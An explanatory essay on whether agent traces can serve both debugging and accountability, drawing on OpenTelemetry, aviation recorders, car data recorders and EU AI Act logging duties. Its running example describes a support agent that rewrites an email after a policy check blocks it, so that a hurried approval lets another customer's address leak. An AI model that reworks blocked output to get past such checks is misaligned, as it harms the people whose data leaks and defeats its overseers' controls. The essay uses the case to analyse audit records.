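# Can one trace serve both debugging and accountability for autonomous agents?

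## What debugging and accountability each ask of an agent's record

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools that act on other systems. It might search a database, edit a file, issue a refund or send a message. The agent uses a language model to produce text, including requests to use tools. The model cannot carry out those requests itself, so the software around it, called the harness, runs the tool calls. The harness also builds the model's prompts and stores its memory. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses "harness" more broadly, to include permissions, policy checks and the points at which a human has to approve something.

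Engineers usually have the harness record each run in a trace so that they can find out why an agent failed, because an agent that fails at step nine may have gone wrong at step two. Regulators, courts and people harmed by an agent now have reasons to read the trace too, but they want to know who is responsible for what the agent did.

### An example run and its trace

This invented case is adapted from one in *Auditable Agents* by Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026). A customer writes to an online retailer to ask where her parcel is. The retailer's support agent opens her file, and then the file of a second customer, whose house the courier took the parcel to by mistake. The agent drafts an email, but a policy check, code in the harness that inspects outgoing messages, blocks it. The agent rewrites the email, and the harness shows the new version to an employee, who is in a hurry and approves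 it. The email tells the first customer where her parcel went by giving her the second customer's home address.

A trace of this run consists of spans, each recording one step. The most common vocabulary for spans comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes formats for monitoring software. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a span has a name, a start and end time, a status, and attributes, which are labelled values such as the agent's version. It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace, and the identifier of its parent, the step that started it. The span for the whole run has no parent. When the harness calls another machine, it can pass the identifiers along so that spans from both machines later join into one trace.

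OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still have "Development" status, give standard names to an agent's steps: `invoke_agent` for the run, `chat` for a model call and `execute_tool` for a tool call. The table below shows how the retailer's trace might look with those names. It omits the model calls in which the agent chose the files and ended the run.

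| Span | Parent | Seconds from start | Operation | Some attributes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.0–22.4 | `invoke_agent support` | agent version 2.3 | Unset |
| B | A | 1.6–2.1 | `execute_tool open_customer_files` | tool type: datastore | Unset |
| C | A | 2.2–6.9 | `chat` | 3,140 tokens in, 190 out | Unset |
| D | A | 7.0–7.1 | `execute_tool send_email` | error type: policy_block | Error |
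| E | A | 7.2–11.5 | `chat` | 3,420 tokens in, 205 out | Unset |
| F | A | 11.6–20.8 | `execute_tool send_email` | tool type: extension | Unset |

"Unset" is the default status and means that the step finished without an error. The only error in this trace is therefore the block, which was the only time a safeguard worked. The email that did the harm looks like a success because the mail server accepted it. The approval appears only as part of span F's duration. The span lasted about nine seconds, while sending an email normally takes a fraction of a second, and nothing in it separates the time the request spent waiting from the time the employee spent reading. A retailer could add a separate span for the approval. The address is also missing because the conventions leave out message text unless the operator opts in. No span covers the disclosure itself, which happened when a stranger opened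 her mail.

### Debugging

Debugging means finding out why a system misbehaved in order to change it. In *Debugging*, a chapter of a software engineering textbook, Ko distinguishes three things that people call bugs. A defect is a part of the program that may make it behave contrary to its requirements. A fault is a wrong state that the defect produces while the program runs, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. The engineer works back from a failure to the defect and removes it. This involves reproducing the failure, trimming the input to the smallest one that still triggers it, and then looking for the cause, for example by comparing a failed run with a successful one.

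For the leaked address, an engineer might run the customer's question through the agent again with the same two files. The engineer might find that the file tool returns full addresses when a town name would do, or that the policy check recognises an address on separate lines but misses one inside a sentence. Either problem would be worth fixing, and the engineer would not have to prove to a legal standard which one caused the leak.

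Ko has conventional programs in mind, and agents make the first step harder. *AI Trust OS* (2026) notes that applications built on language models give probabilistic outputs that are hard to predict from the model or the prompt. A second attempt may produce a harmless email. The original trace is therefore more valuable to the engineer than it would be for an ordinary program, though the engineer can also run the task fifty times and see how often the address appears.

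Debugging leaves engineers free to decide not to fix a defect, and Ko notes that developers close to a release sometimes leave one unfixed because the fix is too risky. Engineers also depend on requirements that somebody else should have written down. If the retailer never stated that an email must not contain another customer's address, its engineers can reasonably disagree about whether including one is a defect.

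### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the judgement may have consequences. The forum is whoever asks for the account and can act on it, such as a court, a regulator, an employer or an affected person. This definition gives researchers something they can check for, and it is narrower than everyday use, in which "accountability" is often loose praise for openness or good conduct.

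Giving an account has three stages in this scheme: the actor informs the forum, the two debate, and the forum judges. A trace belongs mainly to the informing stage. If the retailer published all its traces, it would be transparent, but Bovens does not count transparency as accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Accountability also requires that the actor could face consequences, though these can be informal and need not follow in every case. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone, for example, may still be very effective in getting people redress. Shi and DiFranzo apply the definition to agents and conclude that a log may be evidence within an accountability procedure but does not amount to one.

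Bovens's actors are people and organisations. Nobody can usefully fine or dismiss the support agent, so the actor in the retailer's case has to be the retailer, the employee who clicked, the firm that built the agent, or some combination of them. Outsiders find it hard to work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct, which is known as the problem of many hands. The retailer has the problem of many eyes. It may have to answer to a data protection authority, a court and its own board at once, and each will want different information and apply different criteria. The customer whose address leaked is also a forum, though a weak one. She can demand an explanation but will usually need a regulator or a court to impose any consequences. Bovens has similar doubts about clients and interest groups, who often lack the power to judge and sanction.

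Nian and colleagues call a system accountable when an auditor can determine from its record whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. They call the property that makes this possible auditability, and break it into five conditions. A system could meet their definition of accountability without anyone being obliged to answer to anybody, which Bovens's definition requires. Below, "accountability" has Bovens's meaning, and an accountability record is one that somebody keeps so that a forum can establish what happened, under whose authority and whether the rules were followed.

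### Different questions about the same run

An engineer wants a change that will prevent a recurrence, while a forum wants to know what was done, by whose authority, against which rule, and who must answer for it. For the retailer's email, they might ask the following questions.

| Moment in the run | An engineer asks | A forum asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens both files | Why did the tool return a full address? | Who allowed the agent to read the second customer's file, and for what purpose? |
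| The check blocks the draft | Which pattern did the check match? | Which rule was in force, and what did it forbid? |
| The agent rewrites the email | What in the error message led the model to this wording? | Did the new version comply with the rule or get round it? |
| The employee approves | Did the screen show the whole email? | Who approved it, what did they see, and did they have the authority? |
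| The email discloses the address | What change would stop this? | Who owes the second customer an answer, and what remedy? |

The questions overlap in places. For example, everyone needs to know what the approval screen showed. But a record can answer most of the questions in the middle column and few of those in the right-hand one. Nian and colleagues make this point about their own version of the case. If the record omits the blocked attempt and the approval, an auditor sees a database query and an email, and cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that circumvented policy. They report that current traces rarely represent retries, approvals and handoffs as identifiable phases. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a short company newsletter article, finds the same slant in OpenTelemetry's conventions, whose attributes identify the software that ran but not the person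 who authorised it to act.

Some evidence suggests that the slant is general. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, and coded which functions each document made clear. Monitoring or traces were clear in 37, and the limits of the agent's authority were clear in 17. A way to challenge an action was clear in only one, which came from general work on contestable AI and did not describe a running agent. One person did the coding, the sample was chosen for its detail, and companies may have controls that they do not describe in public. The counts therefore indicate what builders of agents choose to write about, but they cannot establish how many deployed systems lack a way to challenge an action.

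### How the two uses differ in practice

The reader of a debugging trace is an insider who knows what the tools are called, can open the code and can ask a colleague what an odd attribute means. A judge has none of these advantages, and accountability forums also differ in what they need. According to Shi and DiFranzo, auditors need policy versions, permissions and retained decisions, whereas an affected outsider may need only the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to have the action corrected. Sending the second customer the whole trace would make this information hard to find, and might well expose the first customer's data to her in turn.

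Engineers also read the record early, often while the same version of the agent is still running. Forums read it later, because accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective. By the end of a complaint, an investigation and a hearing, the model and harness may have been replaced, the employee may have left the company, and whatever the engineers knew from context but never wrote down may be lost.

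Gaps in the record trouble engineers less than they trouble a forum, because a defect that matters will usually recur. Engineers can work from a sample of runs, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list the attributes that a harness should set at the start of a span so that sampling software can use them. A forum asks about one email, and if that email's run was not sampled, other traces cannot replace it. Even a trace that was kept may lack the field the forum needs. Nian and colleagues show that a rule such as "this tool requires prior user approval" is undecidable when no step in the record has a field for approval, however many other events the log contains.

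The need for proof differs for a related reason. An engineer can test a diagnosis by making the change and seeing whether the failure comes back, so a misleading trace sets her back an afternoon. A forum can't run such a test and has to judge a past event from a record that the retailer's own software wrote and its staff may be able to edit, when the retailer has an interest in the result. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection that would reveal later changes to the record.

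Debugging and accountability also differ on how long the trace should be kept. Once the fix is in place, the engineers have little use for the trace, which costs money to store and may be full of customers' data. A forum needs it to last at least until the people affected have discovered what happened and had time to complain. But accountability does not justify keeping everything. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs create privacy and surveillance risks, and they want limits on purpose, access and retention. The retailer may also have a self-serving reason to delete the trace, since it could count against the company. The second customer has reasons to want the trace both kept and deleted, because it would support her complaint but may also contain another copy of her address.

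### Three answers in dispute

One answer is that good telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself for its engineers, is enough for both debugging and accountability. *AI Trust OS* and *Traccia* (2026) lean this way, and both propose governance platforms built on such data. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also leans this way, calling for accountability through structured execution traces, but it adds that a record of provenance is not sufficient by itself.

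Another view is that telemetry is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. Nian and colleagues hold this view, as do Shi and DiFranzo, who distinguish a trace from accountability evidence.

The remaining answer is to keep the debugging and accountability records separate, with the evidence in its own format. One possible design is the portable, tamper-evident and replayable capsule that *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes for each agent session.

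## Deciding what the record is for: lessons from aircraft, cars and robots

Aircraft have carried recorders since the 1950s, and pilots, airlines, investigators and courts still argue over who may use the recordings. Much like the retailer, they have to decide what the record is for. A recording of one flight can help an engineer fix a fault, help an investigator prevent the next crash, or help an employer or prosecutor punish the crew. Aviation law treats these uses differently, even when the data comes from the same device. Car regulators and roboticists have adopted recorders too, sometimes without the rules on how the recordings may be used.

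### What aircraft recorders store

An airliner has one recorder for sound and another, the flight data recorder, for measurements. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a short history of the flight data recorder. Larger aircraft first carried one in 1958. Early recorders stored navigation data and control movements. Engineers later added autopilot settings, such as the selected altitude, and readings from the aircraft's systems. A modern recorder stores more than 1,000 parameters, normally for the last 25 hours of operation.

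The cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and the sounds around them. Investigators can use clicks and engine noise to work out how fast an engine was turning or when the landing gear came down. The recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and, once full, records over its oldest sound. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, later required two hours, and the FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises that to 25 hours for newly built aircraft.

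Two hours of recording was enough for a catastrophic crash, which cuts the power and stops the recorder, but often too little for an incident that everyone survived. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time airline officials learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, therefore had no direct evidence of how the crew had made its decisions. The NTSB listed 14 events with overwritten recordings between 2003 and 2018, and had encountered at least 14 more by January 2024.

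A longer recording costs little, at most about $5,209 extra per aircraft by the FAA's estimate, but somebody still has to preserve it. The voice data from Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 was lost to investigators, and *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that the loss prompted an FAA safety alert in July 2026. The retailer may face a longer delay than an airline, because the customer whose address leaked may not find out for weeks. A system that deletes its oldest traces first could have deleted hers by then.

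### Who may use a cockpit recording

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for accident investigation in *Annex 13* (2024). Under these standards, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must have an independent investigation authority, whose work is separate from any proceedings about blame. *Annex 13* also specifies in its definition of "causes" that identifying them does not imply fault.

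This makes the flight recorder an odd model for accountability. The investigator is an outsider, like a judge or regulator, but she asks what an engineer would ask, which is what change would prevent a similar accident. She can recommend that change but cannot order it. In Bovens's terms, somebody else has to judge the actor and impose the consequences.

Annex 13 also bars states from releasing cockpit voice or image recordings, their transcripts or witness statements for purposes other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that disclosure or use outweighs the likely harm to that investigation and future ones. The protection is strictest for records of what people said and did in the cockpit. The flight data recorder's raw readings are not on the list of protected records, although the investigators' analysis of them is.

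ICAO's reason is that people who expect the record to be used against them will stop speaking openly to investigators. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) connects this with a wider rule for safety reporting: staff must be able to trust that nobody will punish them for acts or omissions in keeping with their training and experience. This principle, known in aviation as just culture, doesn't excuse wilful misconduct. Older ICAO guidance adds that crews may see compulsory recording at work as an unfair intrusion that other professions are spared.

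Pilots' groups made a similar argument against the 25-hour recorder. Some predicted that crews would censor themselves for fear that employers would misunderstand them, and that this could lead to mishaps. Neither ICAO's note nor the FAA's summary of the comments contains any measurement of how much less people say. The FAA went ahead because it judged the investigative need greater than the privacy concern.

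US law allows cockpit recordings to be used in court under limited conditions. Under *49 USC 1114*, the NTSB may not publish a recording but must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. A party to a lawsuit who wants more must meet the conditions in *Title 49*. The judge first reviews the recording in private, and can release it to the party only if the party could not otherwise get a fair trial. The judge must then limit its use to that case, and can admit it as evidence only under seal. No part of the NTSB's report can be evidence in a civil action for damages. The FAA may not use the recording to fine a pilot or to act against a pilot's certificate.

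These protections have gaps. After an investigation, the FAA returns the recorder to the aircraft's owner or operator and does not regulate later use of the data. The operator is often the pilot's employer, whose judgment matters most to many pilots. Recordings also leak. After a Spanair airliner crashed in 2008, the final cockpit audio reached the Spanish news media and then the internet, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Desjardin reports that ICAO's audits put worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing these recordings at about 49% in October 2020.

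At the retailer, the employee who approved the email is the nearest equivalent of the pilot. If she expects the trace to be used to discipline her, she may stop explaining her approvals, or stop mentioning the ones she regrets. Engineers may likewise become less candid in their notes about a failure. But this argument applies only to people, who have careers to protect, so it gives no reason to withhold the agent's own tool calls from a court.

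### Routine flight data

Airlines study data from ordinary flights as well as from accidents. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) programme, an airline searches this routine data for trends, such as overly steep approaches at one airport. It can then change its training, procedures or maintenance and check later flights to see whether the change worked. Engineers use agents' traces in a similar way.

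Under the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency does not use FOQA data from an approved programme against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, the airline sends the FAA aggregate data and reports each correction it makes. Airlines and pilots' associations had told the FAA that they would leave the voluntary scheme unless it gave up using the data for enforcement. The FAA first offered to give up only punitive action and keep the data available for "remedial" enforcement, but it dropped the idea after most commenters objected that this would ruin the scheme. The FAA can still withdraw its approval from an airline that does not correct problems found in the data, and it can act on evidence from other sources, such as its own inspections.

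The rule binds only the FAA. AVweb's *FOQA* lists two further fears, that the public will obtain the data through freedom of information requests and that opponents will obtain it in lawsuits. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) deals with the first fear for data the agency receives, but does not settle what an airline must hand over in a civil case.

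Airlines commonly used a supplementary recorder for FOQA, but the rule allows them to take the data from the mandatory flight data recorder, and the FAA expected that one recorder might eventually be enough for both purposes. The same measurements can therefore serve routine improvement and accident investigation, provided that different rules govern each use. This suggests that debugging and accountability don't always need separate recording equipment. The evidence is weaker for agents because their traces may be full of people's words, while FOQA data consists of measurements.

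The bargain also weakens accountability, which an agent's operator might be happy to overlook. The FAA gave up a means of holding airlines to account because it expected safer flights in return. If a data protection authority made the same promise to the retailer, the retailer could study its leaks without fear that its own analysis would lead to a fine. But the customer whose address had already leaked might reasonably object that she gained nothing from the arrangement.

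### The dispute over cockpit cameras

A voice recorder is of little help when a pilot silently moves the wrong switch. In 2000, after the EgyptAir crash of 1999 killed 217 people, NTSB chairman Jim Hall urged the FAA to require image recorders in airliners. The NTSB blamed that crash on a deliberate act by the first officer (The Jakarta Post, *Air India crash rekindles debate over cockpit video recorders*, 2025). The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* lists later crashes in Texas, Indonesia and Ethiopia in which video would have helped establish what the crews did. Video from a helicopter that crashed in 2023 allowed Australian investigators to determine that the pilot had been distracted, according to The Independent's *Air India crash reignites decades-old debate*.

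The FAA has not required cameras, for reasons that include privacy, security and cost. Pilots' unions firmly oppose them as an invasion of privacy, and the Allied Pilots Association has also argued that the benefits are overrated and that investigators have more effective tools. Canada's Transportation Safety Board first recommended image recording in 2003, after the 1998 Swissair crash. It closed the file in March 2026, rating the response only "Satisfactory in Part" (TSB, 2026).

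Legislators have tried to address the unions' concern. Annex 13 protects image recordings in the same way as voice recordings, and since 2018 the US limits on what a party to a lawsuit can obtain have expressly covered still images from cockpit video. IFALPA, the pilots' international federation, still complains in *Protection of all cockpit recordings* that Annex 13 does not clearly cover film from a mobile phone or a separate camera in the cockpit. The Spanair leak also gives pilots a reason to doubt that the rules will be followed. Some supporters of cameras accept that these concerns are real, so the dispute is partly about whether anyone can be trusted to use the video only for its stated purpose.

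The retailer could establish what its employee saw by recording her screen whenever she approves an email. The recording would also show how long she looked at each message, and her manager would probably use that information for other purposes.

### Two recorders in one car

Cars now have separate recorders for two purposes. The first is to show what happened to the vehicle in a crash. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 requires new cars to have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking, the car's position and tilt, and the state of its safety systems from shortly before a collision until just after it. The data has to be anonymised, so the recorder may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number or anything else that would identify the individual car or its owner. National authorities can obtain the data only for accident research and analysis.

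This anonymity is limited, since an investigator who takes the recorder out of a wreck knows whose car it was. But it makes the data hard to use for tracking drivers in general, and researchers who compare thousands of crashes do not need names.

The second question is who or what was driving. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on suitable roads. A car with such a system must also have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The DSSAD logs each time the lane keeping system is switched on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver overriding the system by steering. The DSSAD also logs any crash that triggers the event data recorder, but it does not duplicate that recorder's crash measurements.

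The DSSAD is the closest of these devices to an accountability record. It is small, and its designers chose the entries to answer a question that a court or insurer would ask. An agent's operator could similarly log each time authority passed between a person and the agent, including approvals, refusals and overrides. The retailer's email would need only a few such entries.

Control of a car passes back and forth between the driver and the system, but several parties can contribute to an agent's action at once. For example, a retailer might write the policy, a model choose the wording and an employee approve the result. Even in a car, knowing who had control doesn't settle who was responsible. If a log showed that the driver took control two seconds before the impact, a court would still have to decide whether that was enough time. Lawsuits over Tesla crashes have raised questions like this.

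### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. It argued that the recorder would be critical for finding out why a robot had caused an accident, and therefore essential for establishing accountability and responsibility. This proposal goes further than Annex 13, which separates the investigation of causes from proceedings about blame.

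*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discusses a proposal to give robots an "ethical governor", a component that reasons about the ethics of the robot's actions. The argument is that if the black box recorded the governor's internal states, an investigator could discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. Agents built on language models usually lack such a component. The retailer's policy check comes closest. A record of its internal states could explain why it blocked the first email, but not why the model wrote the second one as it did.

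The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues published in 2022 is for social robots, which interact directly with people. It has three kinds of record. The first describes the robot and must include the name and contact details of a responsible person, which the trace of the retailer's run lacks. The second counts what is stored. The third holds operational data, such as motor positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound clips, text commands and replies, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. In the draft's example, the robot records sensor values every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds and commands whenever they arrive. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

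Only the timing, size and checksum fields in the operational records are mandatory, so a manufacturer could comply without storing any decisions or the reasons for them.

Winfield and colleagues want investigators to use the black box after accidents and near misses, and designers to use it for debugging. It could also help a robot answer a user who asks why it just did something. Data is supposed to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues admit that answering users would break this rule, because the robot would have to read its own black box.

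In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield calls the draft incomplete and explains that it specifies only the data and its format. It does not cover who may read the data, for what purpose or with what protection. He also reports that the project built and tested model recorders for two robots, the small wheeled e-puck and the MIRO. In *What could possibly go wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) proposed experiments on what a recorder would need to log for an accident investigation. Working recorders on two robots are good evidence that the data can be captured, but not that a court or regulator could use it to decide who was responsible.

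### How well the analogy fits software agents

The designers of a flight data recorder know in advance what it will measure. Each parameter has a unit and a plausible range, and the aircraft's basic design stays the same in service. An agent's trace contains whatever customers type and whatever the agent's tools return, and the operator may add new tools every month. A defender of the analogy can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance what pilots will say either, and that the draft for robots has room for free text and manufacturer-defined fields. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* also anticipates different standards for different applications. But this reply makes the voice recorder the right comparison for much of a trace, and aviation law guards voice recordings most closely. An operator who cites the flight recorder as a reason to store every message should expect questions about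 those restrictions too.

Another difference is that a trace can be copied, so a judge and an investigator can each have one. A flight recorder is a single object that both may want. Annex 13 suggests that a judicial official could carry the recordings to the laboratory and so keep custody of them. Copying makes a trace easier to preserve, but every copy could leak, and two copies may differ.

Engineers can also rerun an agent from its recorded inputs, which they can't do with a crash. Defenders can fairly count this as an improvement on crash recorders, and some of the agent recorders proposed in 2026 are built around replay. Replay helps more with finding defects than with judging a past run, because if the agent sends a harmless email the second time, that doesn't prove the first email was harmless.

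The two fields also differ in the size and number of harms. Under Annex 13, an accident involves death, serious injury (for example, one that needs more than 48 hours in hospital), major damage or a missing aircraft. States can fully investigate each accident because there are few. An agent may handle thousands of customers a day and harm some of them slightly. A leaked address would fall far below aviation's threshold and would not get a year-long investigation.

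Aviation also has FOQA, which finds small problems across many ordinary flights, and the ethical black box is meant for near misses as well as accidents. Using records this way works for prevention, but it does much less for the second customer. She wants to know what happened to her address and who will fix it, and she would learn neither from a trend in the aggregate data.

The aviation analogy is weakest on who controls the record. After a crash, Annex 13 gives the investigator in charge unhampered access to the recorders and unrestricted control over them. The retailer's trace stays with the retailer or its software supplier, and no independent investigator comes to collect it. Defenders of the analogy answer that governments built aviation's institutions by law and could do the same for robots and agents. Winfield and colleagues hope that regulators will require black boxes, and *Towards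 Moral Autonomous Systems* calls for protocols for certifying, fitting and maintaining them. There is no technical obstacle to this. But the recorder is the easiest part of the aviation system to copy, and a company that installs one before such institutions exist still has no independent investigator to examine the record.

Even in aviation, investigators are not always independent enough. Some states have ended investigations early or handed them over entirely to other organisations, particularly after suspected acts of unlawful interference, so the final safety report was late or never appeared. In response, ICAO amended Annex 13 in March 2026. The amendment, which applies from November 2028, includes guidance on conflicts of interest and makes clear that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. A state with a conflict of interest can delegate the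 investigation to another state. A company investigating its own agent has the same conflict, but no ICAO standard requires it to let outsiders investigate.

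## Establishing which logs the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) comes closest to requiring agents to keep records of what they do. It requires automatic event logging only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Companies must keep those logs, and authorities can demand them. These duties do not start until December 2027.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops or commissions a system and markets it, and the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. A software company that sells an agent for screening job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses the agent is a deployer. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both.

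### Which agents are high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents, so the provider of an agent has to classify it like any other AI system. A system can be high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Medical devices are an example. Under Article 6(2), a stand-alone system is high-risk if it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, whose eight areas include employment, education and law enforcement.

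The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list in Annex III as exhaustive. A system's intended purpose is the one its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

An agent that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives a recruiter a ranked list is high-risk because Annex III includes recruitment. It is high-risk even if the recruiter makes every final decision, because a person's involvement does not change what the system is for.

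Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that play only a minor part in a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. A tool that sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database could qualify. The exemption does not cover any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, so the screening agent could not qualify. Splitting the agent into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler would not change this, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

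Annex III does not list answering customers' questions about parcels, so the retailer's support agent is ordinarily not high-risk, no matter how much harm one of its emails causes. The AI Act therefore does not require the retailer to log the run that leaked the address. Other laws still apply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability rules among those that providers of agents face at the same time.

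The answer would change if the retailer had the same agent assess customers' creditworthiness before letting them pay by instalments. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* describes a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. It recommends reviewing the classification whenever an agent's purpose, data access, tools or affected users change. A deployer that repurposes an agent in this way can also take on the provider's duties. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose agent marketed as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its materials consistently rule out high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service is not enough to rule them out.

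### When the duties start

The Act's logging duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed in July 2026 and available on EUR-Lex, postponed them from 2 August 2026, the date given in older guides. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Anyone checking an article of the Act should use an amended copy, such as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes.

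The new dates apply to the rules on classification and to Articles 8 to 27, which include most of the logging duties. Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incidents, are in a different chapter whose date did not change. But they concern only high-risk systems, so they should have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

A system already on the market on its compliance date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly. A provider that released a screening agent in November 2027 could in principle keep selling it for years without meeting the logging duties. Few agents stay unchanged for that long, but the 2026 regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

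### What the system must be able to log

Under Article 12, which the Commission reproduces on its AI Act website (European Commission's *Article 12*), a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. It must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have been substantially modified
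- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. If the screening agent's log showed that older applicants' scores fell sharply on the day the provider switched to a new language model, that would be relevant to all three purposes.

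The Act leaves the provider to work out which events are relevant. The logs must give a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, but Article 12 does not specify whether the provider may record only a sample of runs. Its wording requires that the system be able to record events. The Act does not expressly require deployers to keep logging on, although they would struggle to monitor the system without it.

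Article 12(3) sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that pick wanted people out of a crowd. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

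This short list is closer to an accountability record than anything else in the Act's logging rules, because it links a result to named people. A similar entry naming the employee who approved the retailer's email would have answered one of the second customer's questions. But the Act has no such list for screening agents or any other high-risk system.

### Explaining, keeping and handing over the logs

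Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This helps an employer understand a trace written for the provider's engineers, but it does not directly help a rejected applicant. Article 86 gives the applicant a separate right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions. That right does not include access to the logs.

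Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

Who controls the logs depends on where the agent runs. If the provider hosts the screening agent, the employer may hold few of the logs, and the suppliers of the agent's tools may hold others that neither the employer nor the provider can see. Article 25(4) requires the provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The provider could sensibly use that agreement to secure access to the suppliers' logs, although the requirement does not cover tools released under a free and open-source licence.

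Keeping logs for six months may be enough for engineers, but that is a short time for a forum. An applicant might not suspect discrimination until she learns, a year later, who got the job. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises some agents, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. A provider that deleted every log at six months could therefore destroy the best evidence four and a half years before that deadline. The provider might also be breaking the Act's rule that the retention period must be appropriate, but the Act does not say what period is appropriate for recruitment.

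Under Article 21, providers must give a competent authority access to the logs they control if the authority makes a reasoned request. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain information through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. An applicant who complained to an equality body might therefore benefit from the logs without seeing them.

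The AI Office has stronger powers, which the 2026 regulation sets out. It generally supervises agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a screening agent that a model developer sells under its own name. It can copy records during an inspection, question staff and order a company to retain data. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. Aviation has similar limits on the use of recordings, but the purposes of the AI Act include fining the company.

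### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still complies with the Act. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which matters when agents hand work to one another. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

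Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by the screening agent could therefore count. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports normally go to the national authority, but providers supervised by the AI Office report to that office.

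The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the Act's most direct restraint on debugging. An engineer who wants to try changes on the faulty agent might have to wait until her employer has notified the regulator.

### What the Act does not prescribe

Several common claims about the Act's logging rules go further than the text.

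| Claim | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| Every agent must keep logs. | The logging duties cover high-risk systems only. |
| Logs must use a particular format, such as OpenTelemetry's. | Article 12 names no format. |
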